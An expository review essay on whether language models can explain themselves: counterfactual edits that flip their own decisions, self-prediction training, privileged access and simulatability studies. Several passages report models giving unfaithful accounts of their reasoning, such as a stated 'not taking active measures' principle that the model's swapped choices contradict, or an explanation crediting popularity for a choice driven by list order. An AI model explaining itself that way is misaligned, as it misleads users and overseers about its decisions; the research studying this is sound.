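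One success involved the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man weighing 50 kg. The model changed his weight to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model had to change the case of a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel so that a different biopsy finding would be the right answer. It changed the patient to a 24-year-old woman, and its answer stayed the same.

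Other attempts failed because they changed too many details at once. Edits that left the answer unchanged resemble the failures with the minimal prompt, but here they include irrelevant edits, such as the change of sex, as well as edits that were too small. The comparison is also loose because the models had to reach one particular answer out of several, nobody knows the smallest valid edit for these cases, and other language models judged whether each change was plausible, without a clinician checking their judgments. Success rates varied widely around the average, and the best of the six models, Google's medical model MedGemma, succeeded 63% of the time.

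The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest of the seven in the boundary experiment date from April 2025. Capability was only weakly linked to performance among those seven, which is a reason to doubt that progress since then has solved the problem by itself, but seven models released within about a year of one another aren't enough to be sure. Training aimed at the skill may help more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training improved models' predictions of how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour.

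### Whether people want the smallest edit

The case for minimality assumes that the smallest edit is the most useful, and studies of people only partly support this. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people rejected loan applications and asked them to choose, for each one, between two changes that would have secured the loan. Participants chose the nearer change 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nearness was measured by dividing each change by its feature's range and adding the results, which ranks edits in the same order as Gower's distance.

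Participants gave reasons for their choices that the distance doesn't capture. One would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less money. Others picked a change mainly because the alternative required something they considered impossible. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues used a model with separate weights for each person on the difficulty of each change, and separate limits on what that person found acceptable. It predicted 84% of choices. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, likewise found that people's satisfaction depended most on whether a change seemed feasible and whether they trusted the explanation.

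People don't seem to produce minimal edits either. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a computer's mistakes on handwritten digits and simple drawings by changing each image so that the computer would classify it correctly. Their changes were larger than those of an algorithm that searches for the smallest edit, and moved the image toward a typical example of the correct class. This makes sense for images, because the smallest edit can change just a few pixels, which nobody would notice. Llama's tendency to propose a middle-aged graduate looks similar, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to answer such questions the way people do.

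The best evidence for small edits comes from a game. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people fed imaginary aliens combinations of five plants without being told which combinations were healthy. After every second round, they saw a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the better choice closest to their own, and the other saw a better choice taken from the underlying model's training data. The experimenters expected the second group to learn more, but the first group had larger packs of aliens by the last two of the twelve rounds. The analysis covered 74 players. Although the first group played better, it was no better at naming which plants mattered.

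These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different aims. The loan applicants wanted something they could do, while the players were trying to learn how an unfamiliar system responds. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou) argues more generally that the properties a counterfactual needs depend on its user's goal.

The edits in the boundary experiment serve neither the applicant's aim nor the player's. A homeowner hoping for a higher valuation can do little with an edit that requires the largest house in the table. A user who is happy with a larger edit still needs one that changes the label, and about 72% of the edits that the models wrote under the minimal prompt did not.

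## Self-prediction: why the edits miss

To find the smallest edit that flips its label, a model needs a stable decision boundary, and it must be able to tell which of two edits is smaller and accurately predict how it would label each candidate. Mayne and colleagues examined all three conditions, which they call necessary but not sufficient. The boundary was stable and the reasoning models compared distances almost perfectly, so self-prediction was the most likely weak point.

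### The boundary and the distance measure

A model's label can depend on the wording of the question, so an edit that failed under one wording might have worked under another. To check this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and collected Llama 3.3's labels under each, using a temperature of 1 to bring out any instability. The labels varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

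If every edit that worked under at least one of the 50 wordings counted as valid, the validity of Llama's minimal edits would rise only from 15.2% to 22.5%. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures, at least for this model and this table.

For the distance test, the experimenters described one house and four others picked at random, and asked the models which of the four was nearest to the first by Gower's distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the three reasoning models scored 98 to 100% and the other four scored 58 to 72%. Random houses tend to differ a lot, so comparing them is easier than choosing between two small edits.

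A model that knew its own labels but measured distance badly because of poor arithmetic would choose edits that worked but were too large. DeepSeek's Llama picked the nearest house 99.8% of the time, but only 21% of its minimal house-price edits worked.

### Thirty reasoning traces

Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek's Llama wrote out on the house-price task. The model compared several candidates and calculated distances correctly, but its reasoning never explicitly addressed how it would itself label the edited house. The model often referred to the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model it couldn't inspect.

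In one published example, the model had to bring the price of an 8,000-square-foot house below $1.5 million. It reasoned that larger homes and extra bathrooms usually cost more. It then cut the area to 2,000 square feet, removed two bathrooms and a floor, and concluded that this should be enough.

This may be less of a failure than it looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a philosophical view that people can answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true. A model could predict its own label in the same way, by working out what the house would cost, since it will face that question in a fresh context. By this standard the example contains a prediction, but a very rough one, because the model never estimated a price.

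Mayne and colleagues then prompted the model to propose an edit, imagine seeing the edited house in a new context, and predict its own answer. If it expected the label to flip, it was to try a smaller edit, and otherwise a larger one. It had to consider at least five candidates and pick the smallest that it expected to work. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the mean excess distance of the valid edits grew from 0.025 to 0.033. Mayne and colleagues had the impression that the predictions were often wrong, but they did not score them.

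They also report that the model followed the plan well, but their own sample makes this hard to accept. The house in that sample had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculated distances for four one-step changes but predicted its label for only one of them, a reduction to 9,500 square feet. It decided that losing 500 square feet "might be enough" and stopped there. If many of its attempts went this way, the experiment is little evidence of how well the model could have done by working through five candidates.

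### What ordinary training rewards

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior badly because ordinary training doesn't reward them for doing it well. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which teaches it about the outside world. Later, developers reward it for things like helpful replies and correct solutions. Neither stage rewards the model for correctly predicting how it would answer a question in a separate conversation.

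This is a conjecture, and there is little evidence for the finding it builds on, that the model made no attempt at self-prediction. That finding comes from reading one model's written reasoning on one table by hand. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what determines a model's answer. The four models without a reasoning stage had to reply with only the edited data, so they left no reasoning to read.

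Models may also have given more weight to keeping the edit small than to flipping the label, because so much of the minimal prompt is about distance.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) challenges the conjecture more directly. It reports that frontier models gain some special knowledge of their own behavior from standard training, without explicit supervision. If so, a missing reward might explain why models are weak at self-prediction, but it wouldn't mean that they lack the ability entirely.

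The conjecture does make a prediction that others have since tested, which is that models should improve if someone trains them on the task.

### Training models to predict themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how a hint affects its answers. They took multiple-choice exam questions, added a line such as "Hint: A", and recorded the model's answer with and without it. The trained model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. It got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the same model without this training.

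Much of that gain came from correcting a bias. The hint changed the answer on about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. In a similar test with planted hints, *Would this change your answer?* found the opposite bias in the same model, which predicted a change almost every time. The two tests used different prompts, and the untrained model's predictions seem to have depended more on the prompt than on any knowledge of its own behavior.

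The training in *Would this change your answer?* covered a much wider range of behavior. An investigating model looked for odd responses in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts, and reran the target model to see which edits changed its response. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

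The experimenters turned such results into yes-or-no questions and trained two Qwen models on them, one on about 37,000 questions and the other on about 40,000. They then tested the models on a kind of question not in the training data. In these questions, a user describes a dispute and gives an opinion on who is in the wrong, and the model must say whether its verdict would have differed without that opinion.

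After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The 397-billion-parameter model improved less. It never answered yes before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested newer models on nine tasks, including writing an edit that would flip the model's own answer. Their skill score subtracts the score a simple guess would get. For example, if a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" would be right 95% of the time, so only accuracy above 95% counts. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147. The maximum score is 1 on tasks where guessing scores zero, and lower on the others.

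Even strong models mispredicted their own answers in simple cases. The experimenters added a short misleading statement to a grade-school mathematics problem, and GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. When they asked the model about the statement, it predicted that its answer would not change.

Zeng and colleagues then trained models from three families on these tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For the edit-writing task, they ran each proposed edit to see whether it worked, which is close to the reward that Mayne and colleagues had found missing. Average skill rose in all three families, and training on one task often helped with others. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did not reliably help with other tasks.

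So training helps, as the conjecture predicts. But these experiments don't show why the edits in the tables missed, because none of them repeated that test with a trained model. Finding the smallest edit is also harder than judging one supplied by someone else. The model has to judge several candidates, and the ones that matter most are close to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. If it judged each candidate correctly 83% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right only 47% of the time.

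### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to describe its behavior can change that behavior. The Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained was predicting the behavior of the original Qwen, before the training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained this way ends up describing the original model or itself.

Researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint, and turned each pair of answers into an explanation. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They trained the model on these explanations and added a penalty for moving away from its original answers, but the answers still shifted somewhat. If the model now answers B with or without the hint, the explanation it learned is false, because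 removing the hint would no longer change the answer.

In cases like this, the trained model's explanations mostly matched its new behavior, even though every explanation it was trained on described its old behavior. They matched 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63% for decisions to refuse or answer requests from users in different roles. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without training, the model's explanations matched its behavior in only 14 to 18% of all cases on the three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

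To test whether the new behavior being easier to predict explained the result, the experimenters trained a second copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's new answers and explanations. On the exam questions, this copy predicted the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model predicted itself correctly about 88% of the time. The first model's explanations also matched the original Qwen's behavior 78.5% of the time, so the new behavior was no easier for an outsider to learn than the old.

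Guo and colleagues also taught a model answers to nonsense questions about invented science, while training it on explanations for ordinary exam questions only. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned to answer and 79.8% of new ones. It tended to follow the hint on the new ones, so the hard part was predicting which of four meaningless options it would have chosen without the hint, and general knowledge can't help with that. A model with the same explanation training but no training on nonsense questions predicted these answers only at chance, though it had also had less opportunity to learn about them.

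Four further experiments tested more realistic changes by training the model on other material at the same time, including warm, empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more likely to flatter users. Each time, the model's explanations followed the resulting changes in its behavior without new explanation data. A developer could use this to notice unintended effects of training, although each model learned and was tested on only one type of cue.

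The experimenters also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another and measured the effect on its answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model and 0.20 in the untrained one, which suggests that the trained model uses some of the same computation to answer a question and to predict its answer.

The cause of the coupling is less clear. Without the penalty for changing its answers, the model described its old behavior better than its new behavior. Guo and colleagues therefore proposed that the training explanations must stay close to what the model currently does. In one experiment, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the explanations fitted current behavior and vanished at 60%. But their account doesn't explain why training with larger steps, which made the model drift further from its original behavior, strengthened the effect.

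### Privileged access

A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outside model with the same data could not work out. Accurate self-prediction isn't enough to show this, because another model might predict Qwen just as well after seeing thousands of examples of how Qwen responds to hints.

The usual test therefore trains the target model and a different model on identical data about the target. If the target does better on new questions about itself, it may be using something the other model lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same principle without training. A model judges the temperature setting used to generate a sentence, and the experimenters compare its accuracy on its own sentences with that of other models given the same prompts and sentences.

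When Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama 3.1 on the same data about Qwen's responses to hints, Qwen did much better. It was fully correct 83.4% of the time, against 58.1% for Llama 3.1. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage for models' own explanations over those from other models.

*Would this change your answer?* ran the comparison with instruction-tuned versions of the same two models and found no advantage for self-prediction. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The paper tentatively offers two explanations for the conflict. The effect may be fragile, or it may appear only once a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are varied than when they all concern hints.

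Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability mattered at least as much as being the target. However, the target did have an advantage when they paired Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behavior and asked them to predict how they would behave on new questions. The average correlation between their predictions and their actual behavior was 0.19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the same records, reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

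Similarity between models might explain even a clear advantage for the target. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this. When they trained models to describe what parts of Llama 3.1's internal activity represented, Llama 3 did about as well as Llama 3.1 and Qwen did worse, so whatever helped Llama 3.1 was evidently available to the closely related older model too.

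Another problem, raised by Singh and colleagues, is that the answer may be obvious from the question. They reexamined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better. Singh and colleagues then changed the labels so that the text's meaning no longer revealed them, and the models' accuracy fell close to what always guessing the most common label would achieve.

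The same objection applies to much of the house-price table. Any model can guess that another will label a mansion as expensive, but the exact size at which the label changes is harder to guess. Asking one model to find the smallest edit that changes another model's decision would therefore be a good test of privileged access.

Singh and colleagues add that even privileged access would not prove introspection in the strong sense of a model representing its own internal states. The model might just work through the question as usual and report the result.

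A model without privileged access to its own workings could still write valid, minimal edits, because they require only accurate prediction. Privileged access matters more for deciding which model should write them. If a bank's model has none, an outside model trained on its past decisions could explain a refusal just as well, and the bank could use whichever model predicts better. If the bank's model does have privileged access, the bank would lose information by replacing it with an outside model, because that information isn't in any record of past decisions.

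## Simulatability: whether explanations predict other answers

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. A model that can't write a working edit may still give explanations that help.

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has missed no payments in the past year, and approves everyone else only if they earn more than £50,000. It refuses Ana, who earns £28,000 and has missed one payment. When a loan officer asks for the smallest change that would get her approved, the model raises her income to £40,000. It also refuses her at that income, so the edit is invalid. When the officer asks for the model's reasons in plain words, its explanation is that the missed payment counted heavily against Ana and that her income was too low to make up for it.

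The officer must now predict the model's answer for Ben, who also earns £28,000 but has never missed a payment. Knowing only that the model refused Ana, the officer might expect it to refuse Ben too. With the explanation, the officer can correctly predict an approval. Raising Ana's income to £90,000, by contrast, would have been a valid edit but would not have helped the officer predict the answer for Ben.

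Validity depends on one input, which the model itself proposes. Simulatability depends on inputs that someone else chooses, and the observer makes the predictions.

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced this test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), drawing on older research on explanations. They had an observer read a model's explanation and predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, then measured how often the predictions were correct. A high score doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted the same answers without it. More recent studies therefore collect predictions both with and without the explanation.

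The test also depends on whether the explanation bears on the follow-up question. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation can't settle this, because the answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

### Eighteen models and five predictors

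Harry Mayne, who led the decision-boundary study, also co-led *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful in this sense if it reflects how the model really decided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models released in 2025 on seven datasets. Six are tables of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, and bank customers' responses to a marketing campaign. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups.

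A model answered a question about one case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, received the case, the answer and a related case, and predicted the first model's answer for the related case, once without the explanation and once with it. The experimenters used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

In the six tables, both cases in a pair were real entries that differed in at most two features. Changing features artificially can produce cases that don't occur in the data, such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

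The experimenters measured the benefit as normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so NSG is the net share of those errors that the explanation removed. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, for an NSG of about 35%. A negative NSG means that predictors did worse with the explanation.

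The table gives results for ten of the models, in percent. The last column is the share of explanations the experimenters called highly misleading, meaning all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
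| Gemma 3, 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the highest, at 36.5%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family. No model could have reached 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. The experimenters estimated that this inconsistency limits the 32-billion-parameter Qwen to 78% and the largest Gemma to 91%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has another cause.

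NSG varied widely between datasets. It averaged 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, NSG on the dilemmas was −30%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The men died both times, so the victims' sex predicts these two choices better than the stated principle does.

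An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its prediction when those features changed. However, the share of highly misleading explanations includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure only such faults.

Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions of change. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they did so in 12 to 20%. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had fewer errors to correct and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The best models of late 2026 would probably predict more of the answers correctly without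 the explanation and might gain even less from it.

### Explanations from other models

The experimenters tested whether a model's own explanation helps a predictor more than another sensible explanation would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, using the three best models in each family.

The models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models (35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models') and smallest for the Gemma models (35.0% and 33.2%). An explanation from another model therefore provided around 90% of the benefit.

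One case from the employee dataset shows where the rest can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, junior position, age and education. In the related case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when they read the other model's.

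The experimenters treat this advantage as evidence of privileged access. But the substitute explanations came from models describing their own decisions, without any record of the first model's behavior. The comparison shows that models decide in somewhat different ways and that their explanations reflect some of those differences, but not that an outside model would do worse if it had studied the first model's past answers.

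### How the choice of question changes the result

Explanations helped people much less in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). The experiment used questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, and observers then predicted the models' answers to follow-up questions.

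The experimenters produced the follow-ups in seven ways. For three, they had a language model write a related question. The other four, called pragmatic perturbations, change what a question assumes, how strong its wording is, or how much background it gives. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what speakers expect of one another in conversation.

Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations' clearest effect was on confidence, which rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each type, this is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Seeing the questions a second time might also account for some of the difference.

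Language models acting as observers appeared to gain far more than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. Unlike the people, these observers could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations for follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, the share of questions it answered rose from 77% to 92%, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. It might have got many of the extra questions right without the explanations if it had had to guess.

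The experimenters also measured the flip rate, which is how often the answer to the follow-up differed from the original answer. They report no correlation between flip rates and accuracy gains from explanations, and their figures don't suggest a simple one. One might expect larger gains at high flip rates, because an observer who just repeats the first answer will then often be wrong. The table gives flip rates in percent and accuracy gains in percentage points. The last column uses GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.

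| Follow-up question | Flip rate | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | −2 | 20.5 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5 | 1 | 14.9 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Changes an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president…") | 53.4 | 4 | 18.6 |
| Adds background facts | 34.9 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Replaces a key term ("car" with "sports car") | 40.1 | 4 | 15.1 |
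| Changes a quantity word ("all" to "some") | 39.7 | 2 | 23.4 |

Questions with added background facts had the lowest flip rate. They also produced the largest gain for people and by far the smallest for GPT-4.1, which was already right on 82% of them without an explanation. Among the other six question types, GPT-4.1's gains show no clear relationship to flip rates. Seven types are too few to establish a relationship, and the gains for people are small enough to be mostly noise.

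It seems to matter more whether the explanation mentions what the follow-up changes. Participants did well when they could apply a stated criterion directly to the new question. One participant had an explanation of whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but the follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell what the model would now say. A flip rate measures how many answers changed, but not whether the explanation covered the reason for the change.

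### Unexpected answers in ordinary conversations

In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance which features or questions to vary. The investigations described earlier from *Would this change your answer?* start instead from odd behaviour in real conversations, using a method called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). For the evaluation data, the investigating model tried roughly 10 to 15 edits of each prompt it had selected, and the target model answered every version 30 times.

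One investigator looked into why a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

These experiments provide a test of explanations. An observer reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and judges whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, for which the right answer is yes, and edits that changed it by at most 15 points, for which the right answer is no. The right answers come from rerunning the model, so they don't depend on the investigator's theory of what caused the behaviour.

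The experimenters then asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, why they had behaved as they did. They gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations gave the observers no benefit over reading the conversation alone.

Training the two models to write explanations in the style of the investigator's reports helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of those claims were wrong. The wrong claims could lead strong observers to abandon correct predictions, which weak observers had fewer of to begin with.

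Explanations from three outside tools that describe a model's internal activity didn't help either. An observer's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For claims about the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 both from the conversation alone and with any of the tools. This suggests that the test is hard for explanations of any kind and that self-explanations aren't unusually bad at it.

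The experimenters suggest their result differs from the positive one because they studied odd behaviour in open-ended conversations instead of decisions about rows in a table. An explanation can mention most of the ten or so features in a table row, but a long conversation contains many phrases that might matter. CHIVE also selects for surprising behaviour, which makes a plausible explanation more likely to be wrong.

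In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. An observer who believed the model's sensible explanation would have predicted that the order made no difference.

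The table experiments are therefore more relevant to a bank that wants a rough idea of how its model treats ordinary applicants. An investigator trying to find out why the model made one bizarre decision is closer to the situation in CHIVE, where the model's explanation was no help.

### Whether such tests suit self-explanations

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Many of these tests remove or change the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. It gives three reasons. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can alter its answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it already knows, so that it still labels a review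 positive or negative after every word expressing an opinion has been removed.

They set simulatability aside in a footnote, but the experiments above also change inputs and compare answers, so the objection is relevant to them. Random variation is a problem for any test that runs each input once, as the main experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did. Repeated runs can measure this variation, and both that study and CHIVE used them. Sensitivity to wording can also be measured. When the prompt was rewritten in three ways, the NSG of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen varied only between 26% and 30% on three of the datasets. CHIVE had an agent carry out each edit again from a description, and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up.

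The objection about ignored input is strongest against tests that delete words, because the remaining text may be unlike anything the model would normally see. It is weaker when both inputs are real cases. If an explanation attributes a model's answers to a feature, but the answers stay the same whatever that feature's value, the explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour, and an observer who trusts it will make bad predictions. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

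They would rather ask whether explanations help people make decisions and take action. But they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so this question can't replace a test of accuracy. If Ana's missed payment was the main obstacle and the explanation from the bank's model mentioned only her income, she might spend a year trying to earn slightly more for no benefit.

A false explanation can improve an observer's predictions of a model's answers, a weakness of simulatability that better experiments can't fully remove. Suppose a model's decisions depend on an applicant's neighbourhood, but its explanations attribute them to income. If people in the same neighbourhood tend to have similar incomes, the explanations will still help the observer predict the decisions. A gain in prediction therefore shows that an explanation contains information about the model's answers,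 but doesn't establish that it describes how the model reached them.

### Why useful reasons can accompany failed edits

The positive results are compatible with the failure of most minimal edits, because helping an observer predict answers requires less precision than finding exactly where the label changes. In the table experiments, the experimenters had grouped numbers into broad bands, such as an age between 40 and 50. An explanation that mentions a patient's age and blood pressure can help an observer predict the answer for a younger patient with normal blood pressure. But it doesn't show whether the label changes at 130 mmHg or at 120, and a model needs that threshold to write the smallest edit.

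The related cases in the simulatability test are also easier on average. A smallest edit always lies next to the boundary, whereas the related cases come from the dataset and many are probably far from it. Observers also had a large advantage, since they predicted 64 to 75% of answers correctly before reading any explanation. With the explanation, they were still wrong in about a fifth of cases for most models.

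The difference might also be partly due to the models. The boundary experiment used older ones, and no model appears in both studies, so newer models could be better at both tasks. Giving the same models both tests on the same table would settle this and show whether the models that explain themselves best also write the best edits. For now, a loan officer can use a model's stated reasons as a modest guide to which factors matter to its decision, but has to run the model to find out how much more Ana would need to earn.

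## Finding counterfactuals by testing candidates

Anyone who can run a model can find a working counterfactual without relying on the model's first suggestion. They collect several candidate edits, test each one in a fresh context, and keep those that flip the label. In Ana's case, the loan officer knows that the model refuses her at £40,000 and approves her at £90,000. The officer can keep trying incomes about halfway between the highest one refused and the lowest one approved. Testing £65,000, £52,000, £46,000, £49,000, £50,000 and £51,000 shows that the answer changes between the last two. These six runs find the smallest raise that gets Ana approved, to the nearest thousand pounds, provided the answer changes only once as income rises.

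Searches for text counterfactuals usually use a language model to write the candidates, because text has no scale to search along. For example, there is no obvious midpoint between a hostile film review and an admiring one.

### Sampling until an edit works

Randl et al. sampled varied candidates at a high temperature and checked whether each one was valid. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and concluded that this approach resolves the problem of invalid edits. On average, their method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that scores how much each word contributed to an output by running the model on many versions of the input with parts missing. Their method instead produces a single changed text, so the speed advantage matters mainly to someone who would be satisfied with either kind of explanation.

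They also introduced a formula for estimating how many tries it takes to get a valid edit. The simplest calculation of this kind assumes that tries are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 30% of candidates succeed, a 95% chance of at least one success takes nine tries, since eight give 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94.2% and nine give 96.0%. Someone who stops at the first success will need 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries on average.

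The number of tries varies a lot with the model and the task. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, three small models edited film reviews and the titles of food recall notices, which they had sorted into six classes, including biological hazards, chemical hazards and allergens. The table applies the calculation to their single-try success rates.

| Model | Valid edits, food recalls | Tries for a 95% chance | Valid edits, film reviews | Tries for a 95% chance |
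|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 11% | 26 | 39% | 7 |
| Gemma, 7B | 41% | 6 | 95% | 1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 29% | 9 | 94% | 2 |

These numbers are probably too low for the food recalls, because a model may repeat its mistakes. Llama tended to replace one hazard with another from the same class, such as "salmonella" with "e. coli". Both are bacteria, so the label stayed the same. The Gemma models often just put asterisks around the important word. If a model misunderstands the request the same way every time, nine samples will all fail for the same reason. A higher temperature will help only if it leads the model to a different kind of edit. The paper suggests telling the model which class to aim for, which would probably help more than extra sampling.

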